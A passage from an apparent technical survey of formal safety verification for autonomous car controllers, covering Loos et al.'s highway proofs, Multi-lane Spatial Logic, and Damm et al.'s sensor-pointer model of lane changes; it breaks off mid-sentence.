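In this model, the leader L(i) is shorthand for "the car ahead of i with no other car in between", so it is correct by definition and can't be outdated. Loos and colleagues considered using a sensor pointer that each car would store and refresh, but decided against it because they would then have had to prove that every update was correct. They assume that real cars can identify their leader at every update, and suggest that broadcasting positions and lanes would make this possible.

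### Cars that enter and leave the lane

Loos and colleagues model a lane change, as seen from a single lane, as a car appearing or disappearing. Any number of cars may enter or leave the lane this way before the controllers choose their accelerations.

Removing a car is safe because if i is safely behind j and j is safely behind k, then i is safely behind k once j has gone. A new car n can enter only if it is safely behind the car in front of it and the car behind it is safely behind n. The chain of inequalities then extends these two conditions to all other cars in the lane.

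With the earlier numbers, a car that merges at 30 metres per second between two others at the same speed needs more than 33.75 metres on each side, or 67.5 metres in all. If it merges at 25 metres per second, it needs only 6.25 metres to the faster car ahead but 50.94 metres to the one behind. A gap of 33.75 metres is safe for the car behind but too short for it to accelerate safely, so it may have to brake immediately after the merge.

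The test also deals with the two simultaneous lane changes that place conflicting requirements on the car between them. In this model, lane changes do not rely on other cars making room, so a car may enter only a gap that is already large enough. If several cars enter at once, the program adds them one after another and tests each against the cars already there, including those just added. No time needs to pass between these steps.

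A failed test ends the run, so the model contains no run in which a driver cuts in too closely. The theorem therefore does not guarantee safety if a driver does so.

### Several lanes

In the model of a whole highway, each car has a separate flag for every lane. A car crossing a lane marking has two flags set to 1 and counts as an obstacle in both lanes. A car changing lanes therefore appears in the new lane, stays in both for a time, and then disappears from the old one. Loos and colleagues allow any number of lanes and any sequence of lane changes that passes the entry test.

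The last step of the proof applies the single-lane result to all lanes at once. This works because lanes affect each other only when cars appear or disappear, and the single-lane result already covers both events.

A car on two lanes has only one acceleration, but the traffic on one lane may permit it to accelerate while the traffic on the other requires it to brake. The published derivation doesn't discuss this conflict. An implementation must make the car obey the stricter limit.

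Loos and colleagues' theorem about collisions covers a highway with arbitrarily many cars and lanes, but a machine checked only the two-car theorem it builds on. They provide a KeYmaera proof file for the two-car theorem and written derivations that follow the rules of the logic for the lane and highway theorems.

The model also simplifies the cars and the road:

- All lanes are straight.
- Sensor readings are exact, and all cars receive them at the same moments, never more than ε apart.
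- A chosen acceleration takes effect at once.
- A car can occupy two lanes, but the model has no steering and no sideways path between them.

Loos and colleagues list inaccurate sensors, unsynchronized updates and curved lanes as future work. On their Symbolaris project page, *Toward a Driver's License Test for Robotic Cars*, they write that some news reports exaggerated the results. They defend the use of proofs by arguing that however hard a driving test course is, some controller will pass it and still make systematic mistakes elsewhere.

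### Lost messages and the best timeout

If cars learn about each other by radio, no constant ε is long enough, because any message may fail to arrive. *Efficiency Analysis of Formally Verified Adaptive Cruise Controllers* (Loos, Witmer and colleagues, 2013) calls the assumption of a guaranteed update infeasible and replaces it with a timeout T. If a car hears nothing for T seconds, its driver has to take over. The analysis covers two cars, which now have the same maximum braking B.

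The controller of 2011 has a range of permitted accelerations but no rule for choosing among them. The new one computes a specific value. Assume that the leader brakes at rate B from now on, and that the follower holds an acceleration a for T seconds and then also brakes at rate B. The controller picks the largest a for which the follower still doesn't hit the leader. If D is the gap, this gives

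a = (√(B²T² − 4BTv_f + 8BD + 4v_l²) − BT − 2v_f) / (2T).

The controller limits the result to what the car can do, and it uses a different formula if the follower would stop within T seconds.

The longer a car can go without new information, the more cautiously it must drive in the meantime. Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second with a gap of 40 metres, A = 2 and B = 10 m/s². With a timeout of 1 second, the follower may accelerate at the full 2 m/s². With 2 seconds it has to brake at 2.7 m/s², and with 3.2 seconds at 4.5 m/s².

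This controller was much harder to prove safe. The KeYmaera proof required 334 user interactions and has 661 nodes, although a laptop can check it in 24.2 seconds. Loos and colleagues also show by hand that any larger acceleration could end in a collision, so the controller leaves no margin for the handover to the driver. In the worst case, the follower avoids a crash only if the driver brakes with full force the moment the timeout expires, which a driver who was not watching the road is very unlikely to do.

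A short timeout allows more acceleration but hands control to the driver more often. To find the best compromise, Loos and colleagues give each situation a score of (a + B)/(A + B), which is 1 for full acceleration and 0 for full braking. They multiply this score by the probability that a message arrives in time, so handing control to the driver also counts as 0. Then they average over gaps of up to 200 metres and speeds between 45 and 75 miles per hour, treating all safe combinations as equally likely.

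Cars broadcast ten times a second, and distance weakens the signal. In the radio model that Loos and colleagues use, a single message has a 96% chance of being received at 50 metres, 42% at 100 metres and 4% at 150 metres. If two cars stay 150 metres apart, the chance of receiving at least one message is about 30% within 1 second and 69% within 3.2 seconds.

The average score is highest, at 0.709, for a timeout of 3.2 seconds. That value partly depends on assuming that traffic is spread evenly over all gaps up to 200 metres, which real traffic isn't. Where most cars follow closely, messages arrive more reliably, and a shorter timeout might do better. Loos and colleagues mention more realistic distributions as a possible improvement, along with larger numbers of cars, whose broadcasts would interfere with one another.

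### Why the search for a proof may not end

These models are much closer to a real car than linear hybrid automata are. Speed changes gradually, and a safe gap depends on speed and reaction time. The models also leave the constants A, b, B and ε as symbols, so one proof covers both small cars and heavy lorries, as long as the same limits apply to every vehicle on the road.

No algorithm, however, can decide every question in the logic. Platzer identifies three independent sources of undecidability: the discrete steps, the continuous motion, and the changes in which cars are present and how they are linked. Simplifying only one of them therefore doesn't make the logic decidable.

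Platzer proves a completeness theorem. Given every true statement about quantified differential equations, the rules are enough to prove every true formula about these programs, so no essential rule for loops, choices or new cars is missing. But the theorem doesn't provide a procedure for finding the proofs, because no algorithm can supply all the true statements about quantified differential equations.

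In practice, people have to supply the ideas a proof depends on. For the highway, these were the definition of "safely behind", the division into four levels and the intermediate formula for the hardest case. If the prover finds no proof, that alone doesn't show whether the controller is unsafe, the proposed invariant is too weak, or the search needs another hint or more time.

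## Reasoning about road space: a logic for lane changes, from 2011

In the highway proof of Loos and colleagues, differential equations matter only for a car and the car directly ahead of it. *An Abstract Model for Proving Safety of Multi-Lane Traffic Manoeuvres*, also from 2011, by Hilscher, Linker and colleagues, leaves the equations out. It treats each car as the stretch of road it occupies and proves that no two stretches ever overlap, however many cars there are. It accounts for braking and acceleration only through an assumption.

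### Reserved and claimed space

The road in this model has infinite length and a fixed number of parallel lanes, all in one direction. Each car has a position, a speed and an acceleration, and it can hold two kinds of space:

- A reservation is the space a car holds on its own lane. It starts at the car's rear and covers the car's length plus the distance the car needs to stop. During a lane change, a car has reservations on both lanes.
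- A claim is the space a car wants on a neighbouring lane. It is as long as the reservation, and making a claim is like switching on a turn signal.

Suppose a car is 5 metres long, drives at 30 metres per second and can brake at 5 m/s². It needs 90 metres to stop, so its reservation is 95 metres long. If it brakes at that rate, the front of the reservation stays at the same point on the road while the rear moves forward, until only the car's own 5 metres are left. Braking therefore never takes up new road, and a car whose reservation overlaps no other can always stop without hitting anything.

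The disadvantage of separate reservations is that they require long gaps. With the earlier numbers, Loos and colleagues' "safely behind" requires just over 33.75 metres between two cars at this speed. Separate reservations require 90 metres, which would be enough even if the leader stopped dead. Hilscher and colleagues don't give a formula for the length of a reservation, so the 90-metre figure is based on reserving the whole braking distance.

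Each car needs information about only a finite section of the road, called a view, covering some adjacent lanes over a limited length. A car's standard view contains all lanes up to a fixed horizon ahead and behind. The horizon is far enough away for the fastest car with the weakest brakes to stop within it.

### Formulas about a section of road

Multi-lane Spatial Logic describes what a view contains. In its formulas, "ego" stands for the car that owns the view.

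| Formula | When it is true of a section of road |
|---|---|
| re(c) | The section is one lane wide, and car c's reservation covers all of it |
| cl(c) | The section is one lane wide, and car c's claim covers all of it |
| free | The section is one lane wide and contains no reservation or claim |
| φ ⌢ ψ | A cut across the road can divide the section so that φ is true of the rear part and ψ of the front part |
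| φ written above ψ | A cut between lanes can divide the section so that φ is true of the upper lanes and ψ of the lower ones |
| ⟨φ⟩ | φ is true somewhere in the section |

Formulas may also contain "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not", "for all cars" and "there is a car". The formula ⟨re(ego) ⌢ free⟩ means the road is free directly ahead of ego's reservation. Writing re(ego) above re(ego) describes a car in the middle of a lane change.

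Collision freedom is a short formula in this logic:

for all cars c and d, if c ≠ d, then not ⟨re(c) ∧ re(d)⟩.

In other words, no piece of any lane belongs to two reservations. This also covers two cars at the same position, which the all-pairs form does not, without needing the pointers used in the front-car form. It also contains no distances. Hilscher and colleagues had originally included a way to measure length and were surprised that neither the controllers nor the proofs used it.

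### How a car changes lanes

The lane-change controller is a timed automaton with formulas of the logic as guards and mode invariants. A lane change has six steps:

1. Drive. The car has one reservation and no claim.
2. Claim. The car claims space on a neighbouring lane.
3. Check. There is a conflict if ⟨cl(ego) ∧ (re(c) ∨ cl(c))⟩ is true for some other car c. In that case the car withdraws its claim and returns to step 1.
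4. Reserve. If there is no conflict, the car turns its claim into a reservation within a set time. If a conflict arises before it has done so, it withdraws the claim.
5. Move. The car holds both lanes for the longest time that a lane change can take.
6. Release. The car gives up its reservation on the old lane.

Suppose two cars, on lanes 0 and 2, claim the same gap on lane 1. The overlap is harmless because neither car has started changing lanes, but neither can reserve the gap until the other withdraws its claim. According to Hilscher and colleagues, an earlier safety analysis from the PATH programme did not cover two cars heading for the same lane.

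The safety proof has three assumptions. No reservations overlap at the start, every car uses this lane-change controller, and every car also has a distance controller that keeps reservations apart while cars move and change their acceleration. The proof is an induction on the number of steps. If no reservations overlap so far, the next step is one of the following:

- Time passes or a car changes its acceleration. The distance controllers keep the reservations apart, by assumption.
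- A car makes or withdraws a claim, or releases a lane. No reservation grows.
- Car E turns its claim into a reservation. The controller allows this only if the claim overlaps no other car's reservation, and by the induction hypothesis E's old reservation doesn't overlap one either. E's new reservations cover exactly the space of the old reservation and the claim, so they overlap no other car's.

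E can be any car, so the proof covers any number of cars, although it never considers more than two at a time. It doesn't require a stronger invariant, because the controller checks for conflicts immediately before the only dangerous step. Physics enters the proof only through the assumption about distance controllers. A two-car theorem like that of Loos and colleagues could justify that assumption, but Hilscher and colleagues leave the connection to car dynamics for future work.

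### When a car sees only the bodies of other cars

The controller above works only if a car can detect the full reservation of every car in view, including that car's braking distance. Hilscher and colleagues call this a very strong assumption. In a second version, a car has access to its own braking distance but can detect only the physical size of the others.

The danger then comes from cars behind E. Suppose E claims space on the next lane from the 100-metre mark onwards. Car H is on that lane with its rear at 40 metres. It is 5 metres long, and its reservation covers 95 metres from its rear. E detects 55 metres of free road between H and the claim, but H's reservation extends to 135 metres and so overlaps the claim. A car ahead causes no such problem, because its reservation starts at its rear, which E can detect.

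E therefore broadcasts a request for a helper, which must be a car behind E on the target lane that isn't changing lanes itself. H knows its own reservation and can check for free space between that reservation and E's claim. There is none here, so H does not agree, and E withdraws its claim when the waiting time runs out. If H's rear were at 0 metres, its reservation would end at 95 metres, and H could answer "yes". H would then stay in its lane and refuse other cars' requests to enter the space between H and E until E reported that it had finished or the time for a lane change ran out.

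| | All braking distances known | Only the car's own braking distance known |
|---|---|---|
| What a car perceives of others | Their whole reservations | Their bodies |
| Who checks the space behind the claim | The car changing lanes | The helper |
| What happens if nobody is behind | The car reserves the space | The car reserves the space after finding no possible helper in view |
| Additional assumption | None | The horizon is at least as long as the longest possible reservation |

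The additional assumption makes it safe to proceed without a helper, because no car outside the view can have a reservation that reaches E. The safety proof is otherwise the same induction, with the helper's check replacing E's own. The proof still covers any number of cars, but the model assumes that messages arrive instantly.

### Why no program can decide every formula

Hilscher and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand and left open whether an algorithm could decide formulas of the logic. Linker and Hilscher (2015), in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, showed that no algorithm can do so for an extended version. The extension adds symbols for measurement, ℓ for the length of a section and ω for its number of lanes, so a formula can require 50 metres of free road. It also adds operators for steps. For example, □r(c) φ means that φ is true after car c has turned its claim into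 a reservation.

No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary formula in this extension is satisfiable, meaning true of some possible arrangement of cars. This holds even for formulas that describe only a single instant because they lack the step operators. The proof encodes two-counter machines, as does the proof that reachability is undecidable for hybrid automata. Here, a pattern of cars along the road represents a whole run of the machine.

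The pattern consists of blocks, one for each moment of the run. A block is 5k long, for a fixed length k, and has five parts of equal length:

1. a marker made of a claim, a reservation and another claim
2. the first counter
3. a claim that separates the two counters
4. the second counter
5. a claim that ends the block

A counter's value is the number of reservations in its part of the block, with free space between them. The block's lane represents the machine's current instruction. The formula requires every reservation and every free space to recur exactly 5k further along, except for the instruction's change. If the first counter is 2 and the instruction adds one, the next block must have three reservations in that part. The formula also requires some block to be on the lane that represents halting. It is therefore satisfiable if and only if the machine halts, which no algorithm can determine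 for every machine.

The encoding needs an unlimited number of cars. Their reservations must also have no minimum length, because a part of length k has to hold a counter of any size. Linker and Hilscher note that the marker, rather than the lanes, could represent the current instruction, so measuring length on a single lane is already enough for undecidability.

The proof relies on exact copies at exact distances, but two further results from 2015 show that satisfiability remains undecidable when values are known only approximately, and also when formulas cannot measure length, as in the logic of 2011. Their proofs use context-free grammars, which are sets of rules for generating strings. No algorithm can determine, for every pair of such grammars, whether they have a string in common, and formulas about traffic can encode that question.

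None of this affects the induction for the lane-change controller, which uses only a few particular formulas.

### Proof rules, proof assistants and a fixed number of cars

Linker and Hilscher also provide rules for deriving formulas step by step. Each line of a derivation has a label that gives the arrangement of cars and the view to which the formula applies. The rules are sound, meaning that they never lead from true formulas to a false one. They are not complete, and Linker and Hilscher see no hope of a complete system for a logic based on the real numbers. They used the rules to derive a fact that the 2011 proof relied on: if c can turn a claim into a reservation, then

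(re(c) ∨ cl(c)) ↔ □r(c) re(c).

After the step, c has reserved exactly the space it had reserved or claimed before. The derivation does not depend on the number of cars. However, there are no rules for how positions change over time, so a user has to add any facts about driving as separate formulas.

Linker (2017), in *Hybrid Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, built a version of the logic into Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof a person writes in it. Linker first proved, under a restrictive assumption about sensors, that cars don't collide. To prove this under a weaker assumption, Linker had to change the conditions on the controllers. The machine-checked argument is more reliable than a handwritten proof and covers any number of cars, but a person still has to find the proof.

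Full automation is possible if the number of cars and lanes is fixed, because each formula then becomes a statement about finitely many real numbers, which quantifier elimination can decide. For example, "a cut can divide the section" becomes "there is a number s between the two ends", and re(c) becomes a comparison of end points. The answer holds only for that number of cars. *No Need Knowing Numerous Neighbours* (Fränzle, Hansen and Ody, 2015) works towards an interpretation of the logic that is realizable in practice. *Monitoring of traffic manoeuvres with imprecise information* (Ody, 2020) investigates how to automate reasoning in the logic when sensor readings are inexact.

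### A controller that was safe but could get stuck

The 2011 proof shows that lane changes cause no collisions, but a controller that never changes lanes would also meet that requirement. The proof doesn't show that a car ever reaches its target lane. Reaching it is a liveness property, meaning that something good eventually happens.

Schwammberger (2018), in *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL*, examined both properties with UPPAAL, a tool that automatically explores the behaviour of timed automata. The test road has four lanes and three cars, A, B and E. A and B are nearly side by side with lane 1 between them, and E has no car beside it. All three drive at the same constant speed, so the distances between them along the road never change and the test does not cover rear-end collisions. UPPAAL confirmed in under four seconds that no collision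 is possible during lane changes.

It also found that the original controller can get stuck. A and B can claim lane 1, withdraw and claim it again infinitely often without any time passing, so E never gets to act even though its way is clear. Schwammberger's first repair makes a car wait for a set time after claiming a lane. Some car then always succeeds eventually, but A and B can still keep blocking each other. The second repair adds a wait of one to four time units after a failed attempt. With both repairs, UPPAAL verified that A and B each eventually change lanes, and each check took less than 2.7 seconds. The repaired controller isn't necessarily fair, since one car may get its turn far more often than the other.

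One of these liveness checks took 1,025 seconds with four cars. When a fifth was added, UPPAAL had not finished after a day. Each car adds two automata and a clock, so the running time appears to grow exponentially with the number of cars. Extra lanes added only about 50 milliseconds each, and Schwammberger tried up to 16. This evidence for liveness therefore covers only three or four cars, although the induction covers safety for any number.

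### Signs, cyclists and junctions

Researchers later extended the logic to country roads with oncoming traffic and to junctions. A junction consists of crossing segments, which cars claim and reserve just as they do lanes. Since a turning car doesn't follow a straight lane, its view joins the segments along its route into a virtual lane. Formulas such as re(E) ⌢ free therefore mean the same thing when a car turns.

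Schwammberger and Alves (2021), in *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules*, used this model to express three rules of the UK Highway Code. They added static objects, such as stop signs, and road users that aren't autonomous, such as cyclists and human drivers. Rule 170 tells drivers not to cross or join a road until there is a safe gap. If cs stands for a crossing segment, the corresponding formula for car E is

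⟨(re(E) ∧ not cs) ⌢ (free ∧ not cs) ⌢ (free ∧ ℓ ≥ size(E) ∧ cs)⟩.

The car is on a lane with free road ahead of it, followed by a free stretch of the junction at least as long as the car.

Formalizing a rule means settling points that its wording leaves open. Under Rule 170, drivers should also watch out for other road users, but the rule doesn't specify where or when, so Schwammberger and Alves assume that it applies at every junction at all times. They treat pedestrians as static objects because the model has no pavements. A pedestrian who wants to cross appears at a point on the road, as if a crosswalk had opened across its full width, and disappears afterwards. Their work states the rules precisely but doesn't prove that traffic following them is safe. The 2011 safety theorem doesn't carry over directly, because it assumes that every car uses the lane-change controller, which cyclists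 don't use.

### A finite grid in 2026

In *Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (March 2026), Tulcan, Bohrer and colleagues replace the continuous road with a finite grid of cells and consider a limited number of time steps. Their logic is inspired by Multi-lane Spatial Logic but has more ways to describe how traffic develops over time. "Hybrid" here means that the logic can name particular points, in this case the cells where vehicles are, which differs from its meaning in "hybrid automaton".

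A formula is true or false at a cell and a time. Front φ means that φ is true one cell ahead, and Back, Left and Right work the same way. Other operators concern the next time step, all later times (□), or the period until something happens. The operator @v moves the viewpoint to vehicle v, and ↓u stores the current cell under the name u. If SV is the vehicle under test and POV another one, then

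□ @SV not POV

means that the two never occupy the same cell. To require that POV either stays where it is or moves forward one cell, a formula stores POV's cell as u. At the next step, it requires u to be either POV's new cell or the one behind it.

The model checker searches for traces, which are sequences of grid positions, that satisfy a given formula. Checking one trace is fast, since the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the formula's size times the square of the trace's length. The search is difficult because there are so many traces. For m vehicles on a grid of w × h cells, there are (w·h)^(m·k) traces with k time points. Two vehicles on a 5 × 3 grid have about 579 billion traces of up to five time points.

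Tulcan and colleagues reduce this number with four kinds of assumptions: a condition is true at all times, a vehicle stands still, a vehicle keeps a fixed position relative to another, or a vehicle can make only certain moves. Their fastest algorithm builds traces one step at a time and never generates a move that the assumptions exclude. If each of the two vehicles can only stay or move forward one cell, there are at most four combinations per step. With 225 possible starting positions, this gives at most 76,725 traces instead of 579 billion. They prove that the algorithm generates exactly the traces that satisfy the assumptions.

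They compared three algorithms on two basic formulas and five driving scenarios: following, avoiding a hazard, crossing a junction, overtaking and joining a platoon. Each run was limited to ten minutes. In four of the scenarios, the algorithm without assumptions ran out of time on larger inputs while the faster ones still finished. The exception was the hazard scenario, which they had designed so that the faster algorithms could not save time. In this logic, a hazard is a property that any set of cells may have, whereas a named vehicle occupies a single cell, so the number of possible arrangements of hazards grows very quickly.

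The finite grid guarantees that the search ends. If the search finds no trace with a collision, the scenario is safe for that grid, that number of steps and those vehicles. A user can add vehicles to the platoon, but each check covers only the vehicles named in it. The model uses cells instead of exact distances, so it contains no braking distances. Tulcan and colleagues intend the method for planning manoeuvres and generating test cases offline, and suggest combining it with logics like Platzer's to verify that a controller carries out the plans safely.

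## The 2015 model: cars, sensor pointers, guarded jumps and topology updates

In the highway model of Loos and colleagues, a car's leader is by definition the nearest car ahead, so a car always has the correct leader. Damm and colleagues drop this assumption. In their model, presented in 2015 and extended in 2016, each car stores its neighbours in sensor pointers, and a pointer keeps its old value until some step refreshes it. They also return to linear hybrid automata. This gives up gradual braking, but a program can then carry out checks that required user hints in KeYmaera.

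Damm and colleagues call the whole model a spatial family of hybrid automata. It consists of an unlimited collection of similar automata, one for each car, and a single topology automaton that updates the pointers. "Similar" means that all cars have the same modes and jumps, and that their formulas differ only in the name of the car. They note that their results can be adapted to a finite number of vehicle types, which would cover a mix of cars and lorries.

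### Four pointers and two modes

Each car i has two variables of its own, its position pos(i) and its lane lane(i), which is 1 or 2. It also has four sensor pointers:

- front(i) and back(i) give the closest car ahead and the closest car behind on the same lane.
- sidefront(i) and sideback(i) give the closest car ahead and the closest car behind on the other lane.

A pointer is nil if the sensor detects no car. The notation pos_front(i) means the front car's position according to car i's sensor, so the gap to the front car is pos_front(i) − pos(i). Four distances, d, d′, D and D′, control the two modes, which Damm and colleagues abbreviate as Appr and Rec.

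| | Approach (Appr) | Fall back (Rec) |
|---|---|---|
| Mode invariant | gap ≥ d | gap ≤ D |
| Speed during a flow | between 0 and 100, and at least the speed of the front car | at least 0, and at most the speed of the front car |
| Guard for entering from the other mode | gap ≥ d′ | gap ≤ D′ |

The lane stays constant during every flow. The two-mode follower from the earlier examples is this automaton with d = 20, D′ = 30, d′ = 50 and D = 60.

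The primed distances determine when a car may enter a mode, and the unprimed ones determine how long it may stay. If d′ is larger than d, a car that has just entered approach mode has some room before it must leave again. The same holds for fall-back mode if D′ is smaller than D. This is the idea of the inner envelope, and Damm and colleagues say it already appears in industrial style guides for designing hybrid automata. The model also permits d′ ≤ D′, in which case a car can switch straight back at some gaps.

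A condition about a neighbour applies only if the neighbour exists. A car with no car ahead therefore satisfies both mode invariants automatically, and in approach mode its only limit is the top speed of 100. It can't switch modes, because both guards require a front car. If the road ahead clears while a car is in fall-back mode, the car stays in that mode with no limit on its speed. This is unrealistic, but it doesn't weaken a safety proof, because the proof then covers more behaviour than real cars have.

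A run may start in any state in which every car satisfies its mode invariant, is at least d′ behind its front car, and has correct pointers, as it would just after an update.

### When a car may change lanes

The lane change is a further jump, which always ends in approach mode. Car i may make it if all four of these conditions are true:

- front(i) is not nil, and pos_front(i) − pos(i) ≤ D′.
- back(i) is nil, or pos(i) − pos_back(i) ≥ d′.
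- sideback(i) is nil, or pos(i) − pos_sideback(i) ≥ d′.
- sidefront(i) is nil, or pos_sidefront(i) − pos(i) ≥ d′.

The first condition gives the car a reason to change lanes, and the others ensure that it has room. A car with a clear road ahead never changes lanes, so the model has no rule for returning to the slower lane after overtaking.

The jump has the reset

lane′(i) = 3 − lane(i),

where the prime marks the value after the jump. The reset turns 1 into 2 and 2 into 1. The position stays the same, and so do all the pointers.

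The distance d′ appears in the starting condition, the guard for entering approach mode and the guard for changing lanes. Raising d′ to stop cars from switching modes too often therefore also makes lane changes rarer.

### Current and stored measurements

A pointer only identifies a car. That car's measurements come from continuous sensors, which always give current values, or intermittent sensors, which keep the last measurement until the next one.

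Suppose car A measures the position of its front car B as 30 metres, and B drives at 25 metres per second. Two seconds later, pos_front(A) is 80 with a continuous sensor and still 30 with an intermittent one. The cars in the two-lane model have continuous sensors. These give exact information about the car the pointer refers to, but they don't detect whether another car has moved in between A and B.

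The choice of sensor also affects whether a spatial family is decoupled, meaning that only car i or the topology automaton can reset the numbers in car i's guards. The two-lane model is decoupled because its guards compare only positions, and no jump changes a position. If a guard also tested whether the front car was still in the same lane, the model would no longer be decoupled, because the front car can change lanes in a jump. With intermittent sensors, a family is always decoupled because another car's jump doesn't affect a stored measurement.

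During a flow, the same amount of time passes for every car. Any number of cars can jump at the same instant, changing mode or lane while the others stay as they are. In a decoupled family, none of these simultaneous jumps can make another's guard false.

### One rule for refreshing pointers

The topology automaton has a single mode. It can read the position and lane of every car, but it can change only pointers and stored measurements. It need not correspond to any device on the road. Its jumps can represent one car refreshing its own sensor or a central controller refreshing the sensors of every car in one step.

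The rule for front uses a property Prop(i), which selects the cars whose pointers the step refreshes. Car j is "ahead of" car i if lane(j) = lane(i) and pos(j) > pos(i). If front′(i) is the pointer after the update, the rule for every car i is:

1. If Prop(i) is true and no car is ahead of i, then front′(i) = nil.
2. If Prop(i) is true and some car is ahead of i, then front′(i) is a car ahead of i, and pos(k) ≥ pos(front′(i)) for every car k ahead of i.
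3. If Prop(i) is false, then front′(i) = front(i).

With intermittent sensors, the update must also store the new front car's position, so that pos_front′(i) = pos(front′(i)).

The choice of Prop determines how far the update reaches:

| Prop(i) | Cars that refresh their front pointer |
|---|---|
| i = A | Only car A |
| leader(i) = A | All members of the platoon that A leads, including A |
| true | All cars on the road |

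The last row is a step that the small model theorem of Johnson and Mitra does not cover.

Damm and colleagues require that a suitable new value always exists. For the second part of the rule, this means that if any cars are ahead of i, one of them must be the closest. This is always true for finitely many cars, but the model allows infinitely many. If there were cars 1 metre, 1/2 metre, 1/4 metre and so on ahead of i, none would be the closest. A minimum distance between cars on the same lane rules this out.

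Nothing so far makes an update happen. A timed topology automaton adds a clock for each car and each pointer. The clock c_front(i) runs at rate 1, and every update of front(i) sets it back to 0. The mode invariant of the topology automaton is

0 ≤ c_front(i) ≤ Δt(i) for every car i,

so no more time can pass once a clock has reached its limit Δt(i), and an update has to come first. The limit may differ from car to car. It restricts how long a pointer can go without an update, but a pointer can still become outdated a moment after one.

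### Leaving a platoon

Damm and colleagues allow pointers for communication links as well as sensors. Their example is a platoon, where leader(i) is the leader of car i, and next(i) and prev(i) are the cars linked to i on either side. A leader points to itself.

Suppose three cars K, L and M drive in this order, with K as the leader, next(K) = L and next(L) = M. Car L leaves the platoon in one update:

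- L becomes its own leader, and next′(L) and prev′(L) are nil.
- The car before L now links to the one after it, so next′(K) = M.
- The car after L now links to the one before it, so prev′(M) = K.
- All other next and prev pointers keep their values.

Programmers remove an element from a doubly linked list in the same way. The update changes only the communication links, and L is still physically between K and M. The platoon link prev(M) now points to K, while the sensor pointer front(M) still points to L, the car that M could hit. The platoon example also has numbered pointers from the leader to its followers, which a complete model would need to update too.

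### Four cars and one lane change

Cars A and B are on lane 1, at 0 and 30 metres. Cars C and E are on lane 2, at −40 and 60 metres. Let D′ = 35 and d′ = 25, and keep d = 20 and D = 60. All pointers are correct at first. The guard for A's lane change gives these results:

| Condition | Value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| front(A) = B is at most 35 m away | 30 − 0 = 30 m | true |
| back(A) is nil or at least 25 m away | nil | true |
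| sideback(A) = C is at least 25 m away | 0 − (−40) = 40 m | true |
| sidefront(A) = E is at least 25 m away | 60 − 0 = 60 m | true |

A may therefore change lanes. If d′ were 50 metres, as in the earlier examples, A would have to stay in lane 1, because C is only 40 metres behind.

The jump sets lane(A) to 3 − 1 = 2. A is now on lane 2 between C and E, still at 0 metres. The table gives the front pointers before the jump, after it, and after an update of all cars.

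| Car | Before the change | After the change | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | B (stale) | E |
| B | nil | nil | nil |
| C | E | E (stale) | A |
| E | nil | nil | nil |

Two of the four front pointers are stale between the jump and the update. A's front pointer still gives B, although B is now in the other lane. C's front pointer still gives E, 100 metres ahead, although A is now 40 metres ahead. In total, nine of the sixteen pointers are stale: all four of A's, back(B) and sideback(B), front(C) and sidefront(C), and back(E).

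An update with Prop(i) set to i = A would correct A's front pointer but not C's. C's pointer points to E, and C cannot detect the error by checking E, because E is ahead of it in the same lane. Damm and colleagues therefore suggest updating the sensors of all affected cars together after a lane change.

In the meantime, C adjusts its speed to the wrong car. It must be in approach mode, because a gap of 100 metres is too large for fall-back mode. In approach mode it may drive at up to 100 metres per second and must be at least as fast as E. Suppose C's clock has a limit of 0.1 seconds and stands at 0.04 when A changes lanes. C then refreshes its pointer within 0.06 seconds. Even if A has stopped, the distance between them shrinks by at most 6 metres, to 34. The delay does no harm here, but a car that decides to change lanes based on a stale pointer can collide with a car that its sensors miss.

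The stale pointers can also block a lane change. Every state in a run must satisfy all mode invariants, including the state directly after a jump. A ends its lane change in approach mode, which requires a gap of at least 20 metres to front(A). That pointer still gives B, which is in the lane A has just left. The condition holds here because B is 30 metres away. If B had been only 15 metres ahead, A could not have changed lanes, even if lane 2 had been empty.

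An update must also preserve the mode invariants. The condition on back(i) helps ensure this, even though the car behind gains room when i leaves. Suppose a fifth car F is on lane 1 at −50 metres, in fall-back mode behind A. After A leaves and F updates its pointer, F's front car is B, 80 metres ahead. Fall-back mode allows a gap of at most 60 metres, and an update changes pointers but not modes, so F must switch to approach mode before the update. It can do so because its gap to A, 50 metres, is at least d′, as the guard for A's lane change already checked.

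Sofronie-Stokkermans and Marohn use a simpler lane change in one of their examples from 2025. It directly follows a topology update, and its guard requires only that the car in front on the other lane is more than a distance d_change away. In the same step, the changing car swaps two of its own pointers:

front′(i) = sidefront(i) and sidefront′(i) = front(i).

For A, this immediately gives the correct values, E and B. A similar swap of back and sideback would correct A's other two pointers, but the other cars' five stale pointers would remain, including front(C). Swapping A's pointers is enough to check whether A is far enough from its new front car, as in their example, but not whether the car behind A is safe. They also rename the distances d and D to d_appr and d_rec, and replace the speed limits 0 and 100 with constants v_min and v_max.

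### What the model simplifies

The largest simplification is still that cars can change speed instantly. No guard or mode invariant depends on speed, and the distances d, d′, D and D′ are the same for slow and fast cars. In the four-car example, 25 metres is enough at any speed because the car behind can immediately match the slower car's speed. In the highway proof by Loos and colleagues, a merging car needs more room the faster the car behind it is.

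In the 2015 model, a lane change is instantaneous, so its guard needs to be true only at the moment of the jump, and no other car can act during the manoeuvre. In the models of Loos et al. and Hilscher et al., a car occupies both lanes while it moves across.

The sensors are exact and have unlimited range, so the update rule finds the closest car ahead even if it is ten kilometres away. A proof covers every number of cars because the set of cars can be any set. The set stays the same throughout a run, so no car joins from a slip road or takes an exit.

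Finally, the road has two lanes. The reset 3 − lane(i) depends on this, and so do the pointers sidefront and sideback, since a car in a middle lane would need one pair for each side. With two lanes, two cars can never move into the same gap from opposite sides. Hilscher and colleagues resolve this conflict with claims, and a three-lane version of this model would also have to deal with it.

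## Turning "always safe" into four single-step checks

A safety claim about the two-lane model covers every moment of every run, however many flows, jumps and topology updates the run contains. Computing all the states these runs reach may never end. Damm and colleagues avoid this computation by asking the designer for one more formula, an entry condition. It describes states in which a run may start, and the system must satisfy it again after every jump and update. If it does, four checks decide whether the system is safe, and each covers at most one flow followed by one jump or update.

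### The entry condition

The claims that the method can prove have the form

Entry → □ Safe,

which means that if Entry is true at the start of a run, Safe is true throughout the run. Both are statements about all cars, such as "every car is at least 20 metres behind its front car". Damm and colleagues call the entry condition exhaustive if

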